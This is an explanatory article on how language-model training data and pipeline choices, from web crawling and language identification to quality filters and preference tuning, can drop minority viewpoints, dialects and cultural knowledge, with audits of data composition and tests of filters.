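# Keeping minority viewpoints, dialects and cultural perspectives in AI training data and outputs

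## Background: how a language model is trained and where rare viewpoints can be lost

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, mostly from the web. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train the base model further in shorter stages, called post-training, to answer requests in the way they want. At every stage, developers choose what material to use, and their choices can favour common material over rare material. A model's answers may therefore lack minority opinions, dialects and culturally specific knowledge even though nobody set out to exclude them. Researchers in computational linguistics, psychology and AI alignment (the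 field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend) have been measuring how much of this variety survives training and looking for ways to keep more of it.

### Four things that can be rare

Suppose a farmer in Cumbria, in the north-west of England, writes on a small local forum about the floods in the nearest town. She spells words the way people there say them. Most of the town wants a higher flood wall, but she wants to take down the old river bank and let the water spread over the meadows, including her own. She mentions a field where water collects before the river visibly rises, a warning sign that no map or official report records. She argues from how the river, the grazing, the nesting birds and what neighbours owe one another are all connected, whereas an engineer writing a report would weigh costs against benefits.

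This invented post is rare in its opinion, its language variety, its local knowledge and its way of reasoning, and each of these can easily occur without the others. Rewriting the post in standard English would remove the dialect but keep the rest. A newspaper columnist in London could share the farmer's opinion and know nothing about the field. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) draws a similar distinction between diversity of language, of perspective and of reasoning. It illustrates diversity of reasoning with research in which Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationship, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to use taxonomic categories. Neither grouping is a mistake or an opinion. If a model only ever offered the taxonomic one,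 a way of reasoning would be lost, and an opinion poll would not detect it.

### The post on its way through the pipeline

The usual starting point for pretraining data is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies part of the web about once a month and gives the archive away. Each crawl typically holds more than two billion pages. The crawler ranks web addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site lies to the well-linked core of the web, so a village forum with few incoming links is less likely to be crawled. The crawler also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away, and the forum's owner may have done so for reasons unrelated to what people post. A post there may therefore never enter the archive. Rich Skrenta, who directs the organisation, called the crawl "by no means comprehensive" in a mailing-list exchange, *CC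 as % of the web?* (Thompson and Skrenta, 2025). He wrote that he would like to cover under-represented languages better but worries about the quality of the data.

If it does, software next has to label its language. This step is less reliable than its reputation suggests. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on web text in 109 language varieties that volunteers, mostly native speakers, had labelled line by line. It measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a tool misses text in a language or gives that label to other text. Most tools scored in the 60s, even counting only the languages each one supports. GlotLID, one of the strongest, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text. *CommonLID* also notes that even within English, identifiers do worse on social media posts and non-standard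 varieties, the kind of text the farmer has written.

Better tools would not remove all of this trouble. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) points out that the text alone often does not determine a single correct label when varieties are closely related or the text is very short. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. One of the most common errors in web collections is mistaking a smaller language for a more prominent related one. This happens to Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole with at least 30 million native speakers according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026). When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cleaned their own data by dropping lines that a tool labelled as English, they had to exempt Pidgin because the tool mislabelled too much of it.

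The consequence depends on which language a developer is collecting. A developer who wants Pidgin loses text that is labelled as English, while one who wants English may discard the Cumbrian post because the identifier gives it a low confidence score. Text can also face more than one check. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project for Portuguese, runs a second identifier over its web text and sets a score threshold of 0.87. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a pipeline in which two language filters precede a quality scorer that also marks down text outside the target language, so a dialect post that narrowly passed the filters could still get a lower quality score because of its spelling.

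*Olmo 3* (2025) shows most clearly how much filtering follows, because in it the Allen Institute for AI published its whole recipe for a family of models. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, odd lengths and repetition, together with an English-only language filter, left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Much of what these steps removed was junk, copies or text in other languages, so the totals reveal little about lost perspectives. The next step matters more for the farmer. A classifier gave each remaining document a quality score. It had been trained on positive examples, mostly from chatbot conversations and written explanations, and negative examples from a general web collection. A high score therefore means that a document resembles the positive examples, and an argument in dialect about meadows does not much resemble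 them. The developers then sorted documents by topic and score and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. In their example of the method, they discard the bottom 40 per cent. The final pretraining mix included text from 3.15 billion web documents, about a third of those left after deduplication.

They also raised the share of science, mathematics and software because small trial models did better on the chosen tests that way. They attribute a slight decline on general-knowledge tests to this emphasis. Developers' opinions enter through choices like these, even if no developer has a view about floods. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, that the values of the people who build models can shape how they define a quality filter.

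Some pipelines also normalise text, which means rewriting non-standard spelling in the standard form, so a post can stay in the data but lose its dialect. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) lists normalisation among the steps where language processing has trouble with variation. It also lists tokenisation, which cuts text into the short pieces that a model reads. Difficulty tokenising regional varieties of German is associated with poor performance on later tasks.

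If the post gets through all this, it is used in pretraining, where the model adjusts its internal numbers so that each piece of text becomes more probable given what came before. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this objective pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, so training on more text from a group should make the model represent that group better. But if one text in a thousand about flooding argues for removing river banks, a model that matches this frequency exactly will argue for it in about one answer in a thousand, and somebody who asks once will almost certainly not see it. Sourati and colleagues go further and argue that next-token prediction itself favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers. That is probably truer of how people run the models than of the training objective, since common settings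 for generating text favour the likeliest continuation. The model may retain nothing usable about the farmer's field, which one document mentions once.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers show the base model example requests with good answers, and it learns to answer in the same way. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, they used about 2.3 million examples, many with answers written by other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The assistant picks up those models' default voice and reasoning habits, and the farmer's way of building an argument has to compete with many worked solutions in one style. The developers also filtered directly by viewpoint, removing examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, and removed examples that contained too many Chinese characters.

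Preference tuning then moves the model towards answers that raters like better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The developers tune the language model to raise that score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If eight raters in ten prefer the answer that recommends the wall, that answer scores higher and the tuned model recommends the wall more often. How often the meadows still come up depends, by a known formula, on the balance between score and penalty. Raters who find a dialect hard to read may also mark down answers written in it, whatever those answers argue. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or client, rather than the raters, often chooses which values to prioritise.

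The preferences that can exclude the farmer's answer no longer come only from human raters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and the pairs need not come from people. *Olmo 3* took the preferred answers for its reasoning models from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. In a later stage, a language model scored open-ended chat answers between 0 and 1, and the developers dropped the penalty for straying from the starting model. Neither stage reinforces a viewpoint that the strong model omits and the scoring model does not reward.

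Finally, companies often add safety classifiers to a deployed model. These are separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and can block either. A classifier that mistook dialect words for abuse would block a message that the model could have answered well. One designed to detect sabotage might block advice on taking down a flood bank. The classifiers don't change the model itself, so it could still contain a viewpoint that users never see.

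### Small populations and scarce data

The farmer belongs to a small group, but a group's size doesn't determine how much of its text is in the data. Hindi has about 600 million speakers, the third most of any language, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). That is roughly 7 per cent of humanity. *Chitrakshara* (2026) reports that Hindi makes up about 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl, compared with about 46 per cent for English. Hindi speakers are therefore a data minority, meaning a group whose text is scarce in the collection, whatever its share of the population. A small group can also supply a large share of the data. People who write software are a small part of any country, but GitHub code alone makes up nearly 7 per cent of the pretraining text in *Olmo 3*. A group that writes plenty can still be a data minority in the ratings if few of its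 members work as raters.

This distinction affects which remedies work. Collecting more Hindi text directly addresses the shortage of Hindi, but collecting more text from the farmer's town would not directly address the shortage of her opinion, because even a collection that matched the town exactly would contain far more support for the wall.

### Three meanings of pluralism

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model could properly treat a disagreement like the town's, and later work has largely kept their terms. Suppose a survey asks the townspeople what to do about the floods, and 55 per cent want to raise the wall, 20 per cent to dredge the river, 15 per cent to move the lowest houses, and 10 per cent, including the farmer, to let the meadows flood.

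Under Overton pluralism, one answer presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A view counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. In the town example, an Overton-pluralistic answer describes all four plans. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes a given perspective when asked. If asked to argue for flooding the meadows, it makes a case that the plan's supporters would recognise. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers across many samples occur in the same proportions as in a named population. If asked a thousand times to pick one plan, the model should pick the wall about 550 times, dredging 200, moving houses 150 and the meadows 100.

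A model can meet any one of these and fail the others, as three imaginary models show.

| How the model behaves | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes all four plans when asked an open question, always picks the wall when it must choose, and caricatures the other plans when asked to argue for them | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Recommends the wall unless told otherwise, but argues well for any plan on request | Fails | Meets | Fails |
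| Gives one plan per answer in the proportions 55, 20, 15 and 10, and caricatures the smaller ones on request | Fails | Fails | Meets |

A common measure of the distributional failure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares. For a model that always picks the wall, the differences are 45, 20, 15 and 10 points, so the distance is 45 points out of a possible 100. The model in the last row has a distance of zero, but more than half the people who consult it once will hear only about the wall.

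Each definition requires someone to make a judgement. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one could define the Overton window by a minimum level of support. The farmer's plan would be excluded if the minimum were 15 per cent but included if it were 5, and people disagree about who should set it. Listing views without their level of support can also create a false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each view has. Steering a model by broad labels can lead to stereotypes, such as a caricature of a farmer. Distributional pluralism needs a specified population, and a general assistant with users everywhere has no obvious one.

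The choice of population can also hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the whole population, producing the option half the time, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani also found the research lopsided. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 tied a kind of pluralism firmly enough to real people's judgments to enter the main comparison, and only four of those dealt with Overton pluralism.

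### Why keep rare perspectives

The most immediate reason to preserve minority viewpoints is to serve users fairly. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if developers align a model so heavily with one outlook that it cannot take another, it is of little use to people who do not share that outlook. They also object to treating differences between raters as noise around an average preference, because those differences carry information about what people want.

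Accuracy is another reason to keep rare viewpoints. The farmer's example concerns where water goes, and a model without that fact gives worse advice about the valley, even if it responds fairly. Much cultural knowledge is also factual. In an experiment that Sourati and colleagues review, Indian participants who used a model to help them write about subjects such as food included fewer local rituals and symbols in their essays, so readers learned less about India.

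Varied ideas may also help groups solve problems. Sourati and colleagues cite research that traces innovation to combining ideas from different fields and worldviews. They also cite theoretical work in which decisions across a whole system can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even a very good one. For example, if every town on a river follows the same advice and builds a flood wall, no one learns how well meadows would have handled the water.

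## Audits of training data: whose languages, countries and cultures are in it

An audit counts what training data contains. Auditors usually can't tell from a web page who wrote it, so they count a stand-in for the author's background: the language of the text, the publisher's location, the places the text mentions, or a label that another model assigns. The Cumbrian farmer's post would add one page to the English total and perhaps one to the British total, but neither total would show that she wants the river bank taken down. Audits therefore measure languages, countries and cultural content much more directly than opinions.

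### Counting languages

Common Crawl publishes the mix of languages in each crawl. Its detector, CLD2, recognises 160 languages and lists up to three per page, and Common Crawl counts the page under the first one listed. It runs the detector only on ordinary web pages, so the totals exclude PDFs and other documents. In the test of web text by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, CLD2 had the highest F1 of the eight tools on the languages it supports, at 79.3. But it supports only 68 of the 109 varieties in the test, and counting the other 41 as zero lowered its average to 49.5.

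Pages in a language that the detector doesn't know are counted under another language or under none, so the statistics don't show that the language is missing. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) lists 42 languages for which Common Crawl wanted speakers to check its links. The language detector CLD2 could not recognise seven of them, including Sardinian, Cornish and Buginese. Among those it did recognise, Japanese had 5.2 per cent of the pages in the September 2025 crawl, Welsh 0.009 per cent and Māori 0.0014 per cent.

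For the smallest languages, the choice of language-identification tool can affect article counts more than the data does. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) ran two newer tools over 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl had collected since 2016. The tools' counts for English differed by about 3 per cent. For Eastern Mari, a language of Russia's Volga region, one tool found 6,612 articles and the other 66,556, so either count would reveal little about whether the language was gaining or losing ground online.

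A correct label identifies only the language, so English written in Lagos is counted with English written in Leeds, and African American Language is included in the same total. Text in a language also may not express the views of the people who speak it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection built from Common Crawl, for pages from state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters. State media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages, and almost three-fifths of those came from outlets under state control. For Māori the share was 6.8 per cent, all from independent broadcasters. Collecting more Uyghur text from the same sources would increase the amount of Uyghur in the data but might add few Uyghur viewpoints.

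### One share, several baselines

A group's share of the data shows over- or under-representation only when compared with its share of a population. The usual measure is a representation ratio, the group's share of the data divided by its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, put English at about 42 per cent of Common Crawl's pages in an analysis from around the end of 2025. They compared this with the 18 per cent of people worldwide who speak English, which makes English's share of pages about 2.3 times its share of speakers. The 18 per cent must include second-language speakers, since only about 5 per cent of the world's population speaks English as a first language. Another possible baseline is the share of internet users who speak English, estimated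 at 25.9 per cent.

| Population that English pages are compared with | English share of that population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World population, counting first-language speakers only | About 5% | About 8 |
| Speakers worldwide, including second-language speakers | 18% | 2.3 |
| Internet users | 25.9% | 1.6 |

Each ratio is arithmetically correct but measures something different. The internet-user baseline shows whether the web reflects the people who are online. It excludes everyone without a connection, so their absence from the data doesn't count as underrepresentation. The speaker baseline counts a Nigerian who speaks English at work and Yoruba at home as an English speaker, whichever language she writes in. I expect that most disputes about how biased a dataset is are partly about which baseline to use.

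The choice of comparison population changes the size of the imbalance more than its direction. Hindi makes up about 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl, while about 7 per cent of the world's people speak it, which gives a ratio of 0.03. The ratio would reach 1 only if one person in 500 in the comparison population spoke Hindi.

Estimates of a language's share of the data are no more reliable than the baseline. English accounts for 42 per cent of pages, but W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put it at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026. On Hugging Face, the main public library of AI datasets, Wilson and colleagues found that English-only datasets made up 57 per cent of the volume, although only a tenth of all datasets there declare a language. Estimates also vary between crawls. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida,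 Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) found Portuguese on 2.1 per cent of the pages in one crawl from 2021 and 1.15 per cent in one from 2022. A difference of a few percentage points between two reports on English is therefore weak evidence that its share has changed.

### Locating the publisher

Web addresses offer an easy way to estimate which countries pages come from. For example, .ke is Kenya's domain and .de is Germany's. By this measure, Common Crawl drew 29.7 per cent of its pages in early 2026 from European domains, 8.9 per cent from Asian ones and 0.61 per cent from African ones. North American domains supplied only 1.6 per cent, which clearly understates how much the region publishes, because American sites mostly use .com. Pages under .com and .net, which this method cannot assign to a country, made up 45 per cent.

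Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its ratio of page share to population share is about 0.03. Leaving out every page without a regional ending raises its page share to 1.3 per cent and its ratio to 0.07. Both figures miss African sites with other endings, such as a Lagos newspaper with a .com address. The yearly figures also contain some odd jumps. Britain's .uk fell from 1.75 per cent of pages in 2022 to 0.77 per cent in 2023, then rose to 2.09 per cent in 2024, and Brazil's domain also fell and then rose. A change in the crawling is a likelier explanation than a one-year drop in publishing in both countries.

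Lazzaroni and colleagues assigned news outlets to countries using the web address and four other kinds of evidence: the headquarters recorded in Wikidata, published lists of news outlets, contact details and similar clues on the site, and, for some languages, the outlet's main language. In a check of 225 sites, 88.8 per cent of the assigned countries were correct. The method attributed 22.2 per cent of the articles to the United States, 5.5 per cent to Germany and 3.9 per cent to India. It could not place 16.6 per cent of articles, which came from 42 per cent of the web domains. The unplaced domains averaged about 5,200 articles each, compared with 18,900 for the others, so the method tends to miss small outlets, where rare local viewpoints are perhaps most likely to appear.

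Knowing who published a text does not reveal its subject. An article about Kenya by a journalist in London counts as British. The mix of publishers can also change because some withdraw. Li and colleagues found that state-controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The steepest rise began in late 2024, when independent broadcasters' pages fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to all years, but the 2022 classifications give a similar rise, from 33 to 82 per cent. State media were 0.19 per cent of all English pages in 2025, so the effect on a model's outputs overall may be small, but it could be larger on topics that few other sources cover.

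The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of AI datasets, studied curated datasets rather than the whole web. According to Almeida and colleagues, its 2024 audit of text, speech and video found that South American data made up less than 0.2 per cent on average, with no sign of improvement. By contrast, South American domains' share of Common Crawl's pages rose from 0.8 per cent in 2016 to 3.0 per cent in 2026. Both findings can be true because South Americans can publish more web pages while people elsewhere still assemble nearly all the datasets that developers download.

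### Counting place names

Auditors can also search the text for mentions of places, regardless of who published it. This method counts the London journalist's article towards Kenya, which is appropriate for studying what a model can learn about Kenya but misleading for studying whose account of Kenya it learns.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, applied the method to five large datasets of captioned images. Their program searched the captions for the names of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities, and assigned a caption to a country only when the evidence pointed to a single one. The United States ranked first in four of the datasets, with between 13.6 and 21.2 per cent of the captions assigned to a country. Europe, North America and Oceania together accounted for between 61 and 76.5 per cent. In the fifth dataset, Iceland ranked first with 10.2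 per cent. It has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, so this share is very unlikely to reflect who wrote the captions. Visitors' photographs or a fault in the matching may explain it.

A country's visibility followed its share of world GDP (an average correlation of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match) more closely than its share of world population. Nayeem and Rafiei then ran the program on captions from Wikipedia in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The American share fell to 8.5 per cent, from 20 per cent in the English comparison, but the world's ten largest economies still accounted for more than half of the captions that the program placed in a country. Adding the four languages did more to change which rich countries appeared than to raise the share of poor ones. But all four are major languages of wealthy countries, so the result does not show what effect captions in Hausa or Bengali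 would have.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) replaces the word list with a language model and instructs it not to guess when a caption names no place. That avoids false matches, but both methods miss texts that never name their setting, even when it is obvious to a local reader. Both also classify places only by country, so they would record the farmer's valley as the United Kingdom.

Country totals can also mislead by hiding how narrow the coverage is. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. Of its 4,326 questions, 128 concern Colombia, a large number for a country outside the few that usually dominate. But 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and they traced all 117 to one contributor. SimpleQA is a test rather than training data, but the same thing can happen in any collection where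 a few people or websites supply most of the text about a place.

### Chatbot users and raters

Developers also train on conversations with chatbots and on people's judgments of the answers, so it matters who takes part. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection connected with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. English accounted for 76.3 per cent of the sample. That is 2.9 times its 25.9 per cent share of internet users, an estimate they credit to the International Telecommunication Union. The ratio for web pages is 1.6.

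With 600 conversations, sampling error is only a few percentage points and cannot explain a gap of 50 points. It is less clear how to interpret the gap. Many people who speak several languages write to chatbots in English because the models handle it best. If a Yoruba speaker does this, the audit counts the conversation as English, so part of the excess may result from the models' weakness in other languages.

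There is less evidence on who supplies preference ratings. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025, and 33 of them reported verifying user preferences. Of the 134, 79 had worked directly for a large technology company, including 51 for OpenAI. The respondents came from the messaging channel of a workers' collective, so the survey cannot show what share of the world's ratings Kenyans provide, but it does show that raters and users may live on different continents. Kenyan views may still not reach the reward model, because raters usually apply a client's instructions. Published datasets seldom help show who the annotators were. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 16 tests and image collections and found that nine documented something about their annotators, but none released annotators' attributes in a form that others could analyse.

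### Tagging by another model: The Culture Funnel

Languages and place names are indirect evidence of culture. In *The Culture Funnel* (June 2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, tried to measure cultural content itself and follow it through the stages of training. They argue that many attempts to make models culturally aware assume the knowledge is already in the model and needs only the right prompt, but the later training data may contain too little of it.

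Command-A, a Cohere language model, tagged 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. For each sample, it recorded the subject area, any location or task, and whether the text involved culture. It could label the cultural content as knowledge (a question about the festival of Baisakh Purnima), social dynamics (how to approach Americans on a trip), preference (regret about Brexit) or bias. A looser category called general culture covered foods, holidays, named entities and translation.

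| Dataset | Kind of data | Samples tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.76% |
| ShareLM | Real users' conversations | 2.91 million | 23.9% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0% |

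The "funnel" in the paper's title refers to the fall from 65 per cent to 0.76 per cent. Sahu and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to subject matter. Mathematics, which rarely involves culture, makes up 89 per cent of the OpenThoughts sample and 42 per cent of the Dolci sample.

The 65 per cent figure needs correcting before anyone applies it to a model's training data, because the sample contains too little English. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of the other languages, 80 languages in all. English therefore makes up about 12 per cent of the sample, far below its share of the web. Correcting for this would not remove the gap with the instruction data. In the extreme case where the model had tagged no English documents as cultural, the rate in the other languages would be about 74 per cent. If that rate stayed the same in a collection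 that was 42 per cent English, the overall rate would still be 43 per cent, more than three times the share in the instruction data.

The sampling has a greater effect on the geographic results. India was the most common location in the pretraining sample, and only one North American location reached the top 50. A sample with as many documents in Tamil and Telugu as in German will naturally contain a lot about India. Comparing locations within a single language avoids this problem. Among Spanish documents with cultural content and a location, 31.5 per cent concerned Spain and 13.5 per cent Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Adding languages to the sample widened the range of places, but the proportion of cultural content soon stopped rising.

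A more serious problem is that Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in later training data. A long web page is more likely to mention a custom or a dish than a one-line request is. A prompt such as "What should I cook for a wedding?" might count as having no cultural content even if the answer had plenty. This difference must account for some of the fall. The mix of subjects cannot fully explain the fall within the humanities and arts, where the share drops from 88 per cent of documents to 49 per cent of instruction prompts.

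The conversations in ShareLM offer a fairer comparison, because there too the model tagged only what users wrote. About 24 per cent of them had cultural content, twice the share in the instruction data and roughly thirty times the share in the reasoning data. This supports a narrower claim than the title makes, namely that commonly used post-training data contain less cultural content than the messages people write to chatbots.

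The evidence for a decline from stage to stage is weaker. Preference data have a larger cultural share than instruction data, 17.9 against 12.1 per cent. The reason is again mathematics, which makes up only 4 per cent of the preference sample. Without mathematics, the cultural share of both datasets is between 18 and 19 per cent. Each stage is also represented mainly by one popular dataset, and the choice of dataset can affect the share more than the stage does. Aya, an instruction dataset, reaches 68 per cent, and PRISM, a preference dataset with contributors from many countries, reaches 50 per cent.

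To check the reliability of the tags, three people labelled a subset in each of seven languages or scripts, and Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. On culture, agreement among the people ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, and the model's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 (traditional Chinese) to 0.61 (Hindi). On locations, most scores were above 0.7. Some of the disagreement on culture may be about which kind of culture a text involves, which would not affect the totals. Sahu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the ambiguity of culture rather than to failings of the model. They may be right, but if the model tagged foreign habits as cultural and not American ones, it would distort the results in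 one direction, and more samples would not correct it. A difference as large as 24 per cent against 0.76 per cent could remain even if many tags were wrong, but the one between 12.1 and 17.9 might not.

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether the tags could improve a model. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, producing 3.1 million examples, and used them in two ways with small models of 3.35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one trial, they trained a finished assistant, Tiny Aya Global, further on only the 15 per cent of examples with cultural content, which brought almost no benefit. The assistant's score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, but fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and by 5 points on multilingual mathematics.

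In the other trial they kept all the examples and attached the tags as markers. They removed the markers from half of the prompts during training so that the model would not depend on them. The model scored 8 points higher on NormAd and 6 points higher on BBQ, a test of social bias, than the same base model trained without markers. It did no worse in mathematics and scored 1 point lower on BLEnD. The gain on NormAd is substantial, but the markers also carried the subject, task, language and location, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the cultural tag. The drop on BLEnD fits the idea that markers help a model use what it knows without giving it new knowledge, since translated English prompts could hardly have supplied much.

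### Undisclosed data and learning

These audits depend on data that outsiders can inspect. The companies behind the most widely used models do not publish their training data, which may include licensed books, purchased archives and their users' conversations. An audit of Common Crawl describes one probable source, before filtering and repetition change its share of the training data.

Open collections are an imperfect substitute. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled *Common Corpus*, a collection of about two trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read) from public-domain and openly licensed sources, and documented its sources. Recent models whose developers disclose the size of their data trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. *Common Corpus* also shares less than 2 per cent of its pages with the leading sites in FineWeb, a standard web collection, so its composition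 is a poor guide to that of those models' training data. It is not globally representative either, because Langlais and colleagues took its cultural heritage texts only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, for legal certainty.

Whether a model learns from what is in its training data seems to differ between language and culture. Almeida and colleagues took a small model trained on English and continued its training on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. It did better on Portuguese tests than it did after more training on English, so adding a lot of text in a language improves a model's command of it. In *The Culture Funnel*, neither trial raised the BLEnD score for cultural knowledge. Sahu and colleagues do not know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of what it learned in pretraining the later stages overwrite. Settling either point requires training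 models on different versions of the data and comparing the results, which counting documents cannot replace.

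## Tests of data filters: what they remove and what that does to the model

A group's writing may be scarce in training data because little of it is online or because a data filter removed it, and counting what remains doesn't show which. Researchers can test a filter's effect by running it on texts from known groups and recording what it discards. Some have also trained models on filtered and unfiltered text and compared the results.

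### Three filters and one sentence

Suppose a man in a small Mississippi town posts this on a neighbourhood website: "The creek be rising before the gauge show it." He writes in African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. In AAL, "be rising" means that the creek does this regularly, which "is rising" does not convey. The post is invented, but the filters discussed below are real.

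The simplest filter is a word blocklist. Developers list obscene or offensive words, and a program deletes every page that contains any of them, whatever the context. The developers of C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl, applied such a list. The man's sentence contains no swear word, so it passes. But if a neighbour swears in a reply on the same page, the program deletes the whole page, including the man's sentence.

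Another common filter is a classifier that learns to recognise text resembling a "high-quality" reference collection. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for its 2020 model GPT-3. Their good examples were equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and their other examples were a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier learns a weight for each word and short sequence of words, which is positive if it points towards the reference texts and negative if it points towards the ordinary web. For a new document it adds up the weights and a constant to get a total *s*, then converts that into a probability:

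P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Sequences such as "creek be rising" rarely occur in Wikipedia, so they are unlikely to raise the total. The post also has disadvantages unrelated to dialect. In a sample of student opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 percentage points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

A filter for educational value uses a written rubric instead of reference texts. The best-known one was used to select FineWeb-Edu from the large web collection FineWeb. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint its rubric, which a large language model uses to give a page up to five points for its usefulness in school teaching. Some basic information on an educational topic earns one point. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas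 from school curricula, and the fourth a "clear and consistent writing style". Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so developers train a small model to imitate its scores and typically keep pages that score at least 3. The creek sentence might earn one point for its information about rivers, but it would probably not earn three in any dialect, because school curricula don't cover that creek.

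Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style alone affects these scores by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The model was instructed to keep every fact and add none. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 per cent of the pages changed from rejected to accepted. The score for a chatty review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76. Average scores increased in all 26 subject areas they examined.

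Some of this increase fits the rubric's criteria, and the rewriting may have made some pages easier to teach from. The test also did not isolate dialect, so it does not show how much the AAL grammar would lower the score of the man's post. But it suggests that a filter could reject his post and still accept the same observation in different wording. For example, "Water levels in the creek typically rise before the gauge registers a change" would probably score higher than what he wrote.

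### From the C4 blocklist to personal websites

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist removed AAL disproportionately. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later published document counts with and without the list in *Data Caricatures*. The list reduced C4 from about 395 million documents to about 365 million, a loss of about 8 per cent. It reduced the number that a classifier labels as AAL from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37 per cent. It also made sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much less common, though they had been the most common AAL feature before filtering.

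To study GPT-3's filter, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was one percentage point higher where the population was 14 percentage points more urban, or where house prices were twice as high. Together, the factors explained 14 per cent of the variation in scores between schools.

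Subject matter made a much larger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The comparison of schools did not adjust for subject, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what the students chose to write about.

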